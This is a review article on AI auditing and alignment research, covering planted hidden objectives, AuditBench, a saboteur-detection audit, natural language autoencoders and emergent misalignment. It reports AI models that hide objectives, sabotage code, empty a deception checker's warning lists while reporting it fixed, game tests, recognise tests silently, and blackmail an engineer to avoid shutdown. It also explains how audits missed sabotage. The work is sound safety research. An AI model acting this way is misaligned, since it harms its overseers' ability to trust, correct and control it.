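Since r is random, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number, so each of the two answers is wrong with probability e. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 2e. If 1 per cent of the program's answers are wrong, the corrected answer is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, even for an x that somebody chose to corrupt. Repeating the calculation with 11 different random numbers and taking the majority answer lowers the chance of error to less than one in 30 million, without anyone having to know which inputs were corrupted or why.

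Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to learned models from an untrusted supplier. In their example, a tax authority buys a fraud-detection model that the supplier has secretly made approve certain people's returns. The simple trick fails if the inputs are real numbers from a limited range, because x + r may fall outside the range, where the model's answers mean nothing. Instead, they choose two random points on a straight line through x so that each point, taken alone, is spread evenly over the range. They fit a line to the model's answers at the two points and take its value at x, then repeat this several times and use the median.

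This correction requires no new data, but it magnifies small errors. To guarantee that the corrected answer is off by at most δ, a model with n inputs must have an error below δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 inputs, that limit is δ/2,000. An improved version magnifies errors less if the noise in the real data is harmless.

A different method applies if the right answers come from something like a shallow decision tree. It queries the model only to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates the importance of each from fresh data. This produces a new model that the supplier's hidden choices barely affect.

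These methods make no assumption about how the supplier built the model, but they have two requirements. First, the model must be right on most inputs. The buyer can check this on random samples, because a fault common enough to defeat the methods would show up in them. The methods therefore deal with the rare faults that ordinary testing misses.

Second, the right answers must follow a simple pattern of a known type, such as a linear function, and the buyer must know how the inputs are distributed. This condition excludes most uses of language models. Nobody knows a rule for combining a chatbot's answers to random questions into the right answer to a different question.

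## Auditing models that were given hidden behaviours

Developers need methods for finding a chatbot's faults, since nobody has a rule for correcting faults without finding them. Audits of ordinary models are a poor test of these methods, because nobody knows what the audit should have found. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often they identify it.

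### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment of this kind, which it called an auditing game. Four teams of researchers investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been given a hidden objective of exploiting the mistakes of *reward models* by writing whatever they would overrate. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of a human judge, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well.

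*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic planted the hidden motive. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to advising a visit to the doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. A team could easily notice the odd habits, but to win it had to find the single motive behind them.

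Three of the four teams found the hidden behaviour (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success also depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented paper.

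Anthropic had trained the model to hide its objective only when it answered as the assistant, so two tricks could also get round the concealment. Having the model write the user's next message revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely did so in 11.4 per cent.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model even exploited five biases that they had left out of the second stage, so it seems to have learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. After they trained it to resist questioning, both tricks almost always failed. They found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited a bias, but the pattern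 also responds to chemistry, and they don't know whether it would have helped an auditor.

People can play the auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play it instead. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the result.

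The agents relied on searching the training data and on a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) into a few features from a large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The tool helped only if its training data included the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that it may have been little more than a complicated way to search those documents.

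### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool's performance on one planted fault is weak evidence of how well it finds others. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user. Others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests, or only praise Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

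The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models were trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour. At this point many models admitted the behaviour when questioned. The conversation-trained models did so in about 9 per cent of attempts, and the document-trained models in about 51 per cent.

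The researchers then trained the models to stop confessing. In the milder method, they showed the models answers with the confessions edited out. In the stricter one, they also penalised the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stricter method reduced the confession rate to 1 or 2 per cent. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training.

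The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and it usually had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

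Some tools were *black-box*, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion has the model continue plain text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's messages, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with particular words. The researchers also automated these three techniques with a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. *White-box* tools read or change the model's activations.

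| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three techniques without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

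White-box tools helped with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. The five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent on these models, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the stricter concealment training, these tools did nearly four points worse than chat alone. Average success was 22.2 per cent on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then given the stricter concealment training, and no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

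### Why the black-box tools came out ahead

Much of the black-box tools' lead came from automation. Without the helper model, the same three techniques were no better than chat, partly because the agent made little use of them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The white-box tools had no comparable helper. Those that read activations always analysed the same 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't use them to follow up a suspicion. AuditBench therefore doesn't show that a model's outputs contain more evidence of a fault than its activations do.

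The way the researchers planted the behaviours also favoured black-box tools. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may write similar text when it continues a plain passage. Automated text completion found the fault in 86.6 per cent of runs on these models with the milder concealment training, and in 82.6 per cent with the stricter training.

Models trained on conversations could reveal their hidden behaviour when they wrote the user's messages. When the agent only chatted with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, it rarely identified the behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model wrote messages for imaginary users, some of those users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim in its own messages, saw the difference in the model's replies, and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

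Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to turn it into a diagnosis. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arises partly because agents underuse the tools and partly because the tools distract them. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many pursued Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. Agents with the reports identified the models that defer to mistaken users more often (in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17), but identified the ones with a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (in 37 instead of 60). Changing a model's activations to make it more honest hurt the agent's performance most, because the model often confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent investigated those.

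Good evidence helps an agent little if it can't think of the right explanation, and working out a fault from a clue is much harder than recognising that the clue fits a known fault. For the models that cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder turned up features about competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In one case a sparse autoencoder did help the agent, by highlighting features about AI governance in a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent's successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8. With either automated text completion or prefilling, it succeeded in 15.

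The gap may narrow as agents become more capable, since the agent here was a small model. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, and the agent has that information, so the results can't show how often it would wrongly flag a sound model, which a real audit needs to establish.

### Three saboteurs among five models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include models without a planted fault. They tested whether Anthropic's audit of new models would catch one that was sabotaging the company, for example by damaging its code. They made three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work, and mixed them with two models that had no sabotage training.

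To make each of the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed the model to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded its responses to real internal requests. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained the model on what was left. For one saboteur, the instruction was to do as much damage as possible, and for the other two, it was to sabotage subtly. They also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on documents that supplied a motive by describing how Claude turned against Anthropic after seeing the company commit serious safety violations. They didn't train any of the three to evade the audit.

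Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the others. Some of the evidence was blatant. When one saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception, it emptied the program's lists of warning signs, which left the program unable to detect anything, and reported that the program was fixed.

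Without the researcher, the audit would have caught only the most destructive saboteur. Petri's notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but its overall report and average scores obscured this evidence. Even the two models without sabotage training misbehaved more than a released Claude model, so the averages looked similar. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

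He also missed that one of the subtle saboteurs would reveal its plan in a text completion. When the developers had it continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

The test was easy in two ways. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the audit more chances to catch them, and all of them sometimes acted in ways that no honest mistake could explain. A model that only ever did slightly worse work than it could would be harder to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in another auditing game, about models that deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, black-box access was not enough to identify them. Extra training could bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the scores of honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that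 a model had been holding back.

### Turning activations into sentences

Black-box tools work only if the model writes something revealing. A model that conceals a fault in its answers may still represent it in its activations, but these are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn them into sentences. Nobody knows the correct translation of an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judge a description by how well a second model can recover the activation from it:

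1. They run a text through the model and record the activation at one word, in one chosen layer.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. They compare the result with the original and train both copies to make the difference smaller.

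They score the reconstruction like this, with the errors averaged over many activations:

score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. The descriptions therefore capture much of each activation, but not all of it.

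This score doesn't reward clear or true sentences, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To start them off in plain English, the researchers trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

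The researchers also tested whether the descriptions concern anything that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, put both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended in roughly half of the attempts.

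The method has also helped trace a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with their answers left in the original language. They looked for such data and found it.

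### The auditing game without the training data

In the original game, auditors could search the training data. Real misalignment may not come from any particular documents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) repeated the game with an AI agent that had no access to the data. The agent found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent without one, even if it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations referred to this as a known reward-model bias.

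The choice of layer mattered. An autoencoder for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never connected them to reward models. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the faulty model, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the invented paper as well as on the activation. The clue is still useful to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence that the idea was active when the model chose the chocolate.

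When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once. In that case, the autoencoder did not help. Agents that could also search the data from later stages did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from that data.

Anthropic has also used the method to find out whether Claude recognises tests without saying so. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised the test 16 per cent of the time, although it never wrote that it suspected one. In real conversations, the figure was below 1 per cent.

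The method can also miss such suspicions. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, Claude sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The descriptions showed this suspicion less often than Claude's own words did, apparently because the researchers examined only 50 tokens of each long answer.

### Invented explanations

Some of the verbaliser's output is false. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. Further training did not make false claims less common.

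The reconstruction check doesn't remove false claims, because it scores the description as a whole, and a false claim about the right subject can still help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted single claims, deleting a true one harmed the reconstruction most on average, but deleting a false one about the right subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. They also found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

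These findings are about claims that anyone can check against the text, which isn't possible for claims about what the model was thinking. The verbaliser might produce a plausible description of something the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic therefore treats the descriptions as hypotheses and tries to confirm them by other methods.

In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its descriptions referred to deception only at the moment it gave the answer, and they suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A second method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, confirmed the model had relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool. Someone who considered only the word "deception" could have concluded that the model was planning to deceive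 the user.

The verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so reading every activation becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Using it to monitor a model throughout training takes too much time and compute.

### A brain scan or one layer among several

Amodei hopes for much more than this. He wants a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, first to diagnose a problem and then to check whether the treatment is working. In April 2025, he said Anthropic's goal was to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI would arrive first.

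The experiments with planted faults fall far short of that standard. Even with ten guesses per run, the best tool in AuditBench failed 42 per cent of the time, and it wasn't an interpretability tool. The agent with a natural language autoencoder failed in at least 85 per cent of its runs. These figures are for single runs, however. Bricken and colleagues raised their success rate from 13 to 42 per cent by pooling many runs.

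The main argument for looking inside a model is that a deceptive one could write whatever its auditors hope to read, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. But Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that understanding a model completely enough to rule out deception is too narrow an aim. He also says that interpretability is not a complete solution.

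Finding no deception in a model proves little, because today's interpretability tools explain only part of what a network does. Even someone who understood 99 per cent of a network couldn't rule out deception in the rest. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the tools can't read, and finding the exact cause of a behaviour is intractable in the worst case. It would be inconsistent to dismiss black-box tests because they can be fooled but trust interpretability despite these problems.

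Interpretability can still be useful as one of several layers of defence if it catches some faults that the others miss. Nanda's team found sparse autoencoders good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than simpler tools at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. He describes a simple tool that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers measured how the model's activations differed between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user. They then subtracted this difference to make the model treat the tests as real, so they could again use the tests to look for misalignment.

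AuditBench only weakly supports the idea of a separate layer, since black-box tools did even better where the sparse autoencoder helped. The later version of the auditing game supports it more strongly, because without the training data, the agent almost never found the motive until it could read the activations as text.

### Planted faults and ordinary ones

The success rates matter for real audits only if planted faults resemble those that arise in ordinary training. Planted faults are probably easier to find in some respects. Researchers usually add them by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, which changes a small and recognisable part of its internal representations. An ordinary fault may be more spread out. Ordinary training also seldom includes thousands of documents that describe the fault, so auditors may recover much less through text completion.

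In one respect, planted faults can be harder to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, because researchers often train the model to hide them. A chatbot that has ordinarily learned to flatter people may not try to hide it. But a more capable model with its own reasons to hide a fault might do so better than any model in AuditBench. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault most resembles the faults of future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many kinds. In their results, tools that helped auditors with easy models often hindered them with hard ones.

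The model's fault in the auditing game is realistic, but the way it acquired the fault is not. Real chatbots are known to exploit errors in reward models, which contributes to their flattery, but the model in the game learned to do this from a fictional Oxford paper.

Real audits provide only a partial check, since nobody has a complete list of the faults they should find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. This led METR to think there might be more.

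A better test would use faults that arise roughly as they would in real training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends this because the test model's internal representations are then more likely to match those of a model with the real fault. A tool or repair that works on the test model would then be more likely to work on the real case.

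## Models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, and how they were corrected

In February 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors reported a fault that, unlike those in the auditing experiments, nobody had planted. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers included statements about wanting to kill people or take over the world, although the training data contained no such statements. They called this broad misbehaviour after narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

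### Insecure code and hostile answers

The original study reported misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions, which Betley and co-authors had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6 per cent, which is the fairer estimate.

The main control was a copy of the model trained on secure code. It did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code in general was not the cause. Another copy learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

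*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) lists this result among several findings that surprised the research community. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, suggests that it was hard to foresee because people would describe the training as "producing insecure code" and the outcome as "being generally evil", and nothing in the first description points to the second.

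Wang and colleagues also found that the fault doesn't depend on code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder for a person checking the data to spot.

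Wang and colleagues found the broad misbehaviour even when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers instead of showing it examples. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer. They take this as a hint that the model already contained some representation of misaligned behaviour, which training only had to strengthen.

Later studies differ on how common the fault is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models. In each of two runs per model, they trained one copy on secure code and another on insecure code, and compared how the copies completed 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.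 The insecure-code copies were significantly more misaligned in both runs for only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and in one run for three others.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Differences in training data may explain much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which the model Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42 per cent after training on bad medical advice. Insecure code seems to be a fairly weak cause of misalignment, at least in smaller models.

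*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured misalignment rate can shift substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers, or when the same judge uses a different cut-off. The usual score also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Comparing a rate of 6 per cent in one study with 40 per cent in another may therefore be a poor way to judge which model is worse.

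### Finding a persona inside the model

To find out what the bad training had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after it. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and worked as follows:

1. They ran the original and the misaligned models on 44 questions, measured how much each feature's average activity had risen, and picked 1,000 candidates.
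2. They added each candidate to the activations of the original, well-behaved model, to see which ones made it misbehave without making it incoherent.
3. They kept the ten strongest and subtracted them from the activations of the misaligned models, to see whether the misbehaviour decreased.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature that most strongly controls the behaviour, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in stories and other texts. It also responds to prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by having it play a character. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misaligned answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

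The broad misbehavior may arise because a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the model more likely to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens that character. The character also has opinions about humanity and ideas for getting rich, which the model expresses when asked. Consistent with this explanation, the o3-mini models that were rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

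The evidence for a cause is better here than in most of the psychiatric studies, because the researchers could both increase and reduce the behaviour. But the toxic persona feature is only part of the cause. It made the model recommend more crimes but did not increase its factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did increase them. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

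OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also found several features that became less active during the bad training. Strengthening them again realigned the misaligned models, but suppressing many of these features in the original model did little to make it misbehave. Strengthening a feature can therefore correct misbehavior even when suppressing that feature isn't enough to cause the misbehavior.

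### A warning before the behaviour appears

The toxic persona feature also gave an earlier warning of misalignment than the tests. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. The tests showed misalignment once 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The feature's activity had already risen substantially with 5 per cent bad data, when the models still scored zero on the test for misalignment.

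The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. This is the more impressive result because nobody had chosen the feature to detect that kind of misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues are cautious about how far their results generalise. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared two models separated by only a brief fine-tuning. The feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in their main experiments, but they had selected it using several of those misaligned models. The rise in the feature's activation at 5 per cent bad data counts as an early warning only because more of the same data eventually caused misalignment. A developer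 who saw the same rise during ordinary training wouldn't know whether misalignment would follow.

The researchers also tried the first step of the search without the test questions, using only the training data to see which features had changed. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. Someone reading through those 100 might have become suspicious of the model without already knowing about the fault, but nobody has shown how often such a reader would also suspect a harmless model.

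*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refines the comparison by cancelling out changes caused only by the subject of the training data. Fine-tuning a model on medical advice makes its medical features more active whether the advice is good or bad, so that increase is not a sign of a fault.

### Computing the direction of a trait

A simpler method needs no sparse autoencoder. Developers choose a trait, such as malice, and record the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. If the averages are h₁ and h₀, the direction of the trait is

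d = (h₁ − h₀) / |h₁ − h₀|

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. If fine-tuning moves the model's average activation by (2, 1), the model has moved 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units towards the trait. A move of (4, −3) is much larger, but 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so the trait should not have changed.

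*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses directions of this kind to track a model during fine-tuning. It computes them once, beforehand. At each checkpoint, it runs the model on 115 neutral prompts, averages the activations and measures how far they lie along each direction, so the method doesn't require getting the model to misbehave.

Anthropic's *persona vectors*, from 2025, are also directions for character traits. Anthropic proposed using them before training as well, to flag harmful data. If the answers in a dataset lie further towards malice than the answers the model would have given itself, training on them should push the model towards malice. Developers could then use a diagnostic method to predict the problem and remove those answers before training, rather than repair the model afterwards.

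However, a developer can compute a direction only for a trait that somebody has thought of, so this method can miss changes that a dataset causes in other traits. A search through all the features that changed, like OpenAI's, avoids this problem but can start only after some training.

Other evidence suggests that a model's state before training helps predict the result. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards.

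### How well people can predict side effects

Emergent misalignment is one case of a more general problem, which is that training a model to have one trait changes others. Hunter and colleagues measured this for 24 traits, such as power-seeking, cooperation and spitefulness. They pushed three models towards one trait at a time and measured what happened to the rest. Then they checked how well various forecasts matched the side effects of fine-tuning. In this table, a correlation of 1 means that the forecast ranked all the side effects correctly, and 0 means that it was no help:

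| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model in its system prompt to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning aimed at the same trait | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 (best version) | about 0.35 |
| How strongly similar traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself | 0.23 |

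Doing the experiment on a different model gives the best forecast, though this is closer to testing than to foresight. The system prompt is more useful in practice because a developer can try it in minutes, before training anything. Reasoning about the traits did much worse, whether it came from a strong AI model or from human psychology. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation remains hard to predict.

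They also found that training a model to be good can have harmful side effects. Training for cooperation made the models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the latter by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Training them to reason from moral duties increased self-preservation, and training for virtue ethics increased spitefulness. Some of these effects are the opposite of what human psychology predicts, since cooperative people tend to be agreeable. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, but they counted these effects only if all three models showed them.

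### Reversing the fault

Wang and colleagues corrected a misaligned GPT-4o with surprisingly little retraining. The model had become misaligned through training on 6,000 insecure programs, so they trained it further on secure ones. After 35 steps, with about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. This was the closest anyone had come to the corrective retraining that Behzadan and colleagues proposed as therapy.

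But the two repairs had different results, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the same subject as the bad training reverses that training more effectively, while data from another subject mainly suppresses its broad effects. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

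Part of such a quick recovery can also be an illusion. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. The researchers then found that differences in answer length between their datasets explained most of the effect. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Such a repair is still useful, but more bad data can undo it, so a developer who fine-tunes the model again has to test it again.

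Schreiber and Goldstein prefer to stop training before misalignment develops. In their experiments, the models learned most of the task, writing insecure code, well before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that otherwise led to significant misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model would have learned. They couldn't stop GPT-4o partway, but training it at a much lower learning rate, so that each step changed the model less, removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

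They conclude that the fault is an avoidable result of training for too long, a conclusion that seems too strong. They chose when to stop by testing each checkpoint for misalignment, so the method works only for a fault that somebody already knows how to measure. Qwen3-235B, one of the two large models they stopped early, did about as badly under adversarial prompts as the fully trained version. Zhang and colleagues also tried various training schedules on one narrow task, and found no strong run that learned the task as well but stayed better aligned.

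In another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, developers add a request for the bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to each training example. The model is then following instructions when it writes that code, so training is less likely to strengthen a malicious character. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this lowered the rate of misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 to about 3 per cent, but targeted prompts could bring much of the misalignment back.

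*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects similar results about other repairs. In one study, three methods that developers use in practice lowered the rate of misalignment, but the misalignment that remained appeared only in response to particular triggers, so a test without those triggers would miss it. Some of the triggers were harmless prompts, so an ordinary user could cause the misaligned behavior by accident.

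### Training on the test and training on reasons

Emergent misalignment is unusually easy to study because researchers can produce it in a few hours and know which data caused it. Anthropic, however, had to repair a fault whose cause it didn't know. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for the cause and several attempts to fix the problem.

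The researchers considered three possible explanations for the misbehaviour: the safety training had rewarded it by mistake, another part of the training had caused it, or the safety training had left a gap. They settled on the gap. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation with tools and a goal, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which contains plenty of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

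Two findings support this. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model also misbehaved less after being trained on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, although the stories weren't about the situations in the tests.

For their first repair, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of situations much like the tests, with answers in which the AI resists the temptation. In a second version, they had the model write these answers under an instruction to act on values such as honesty and openness, and deleted the instruction before training. The answers then explained why the AI refused. The third dataset was quite different from the tests. In it, a *user* faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives advice. These are the average rates of misbehaviour on three tests, about blackmail, sabotage and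 framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, AI refuses | 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the tests, AI refuses and explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with moral dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two repairs did equally well on these tests. In a separate automated audit that Anthropic ran across many other situations, the model trained to give advice did best overall, while training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on test-like situations risky, because it makes a fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

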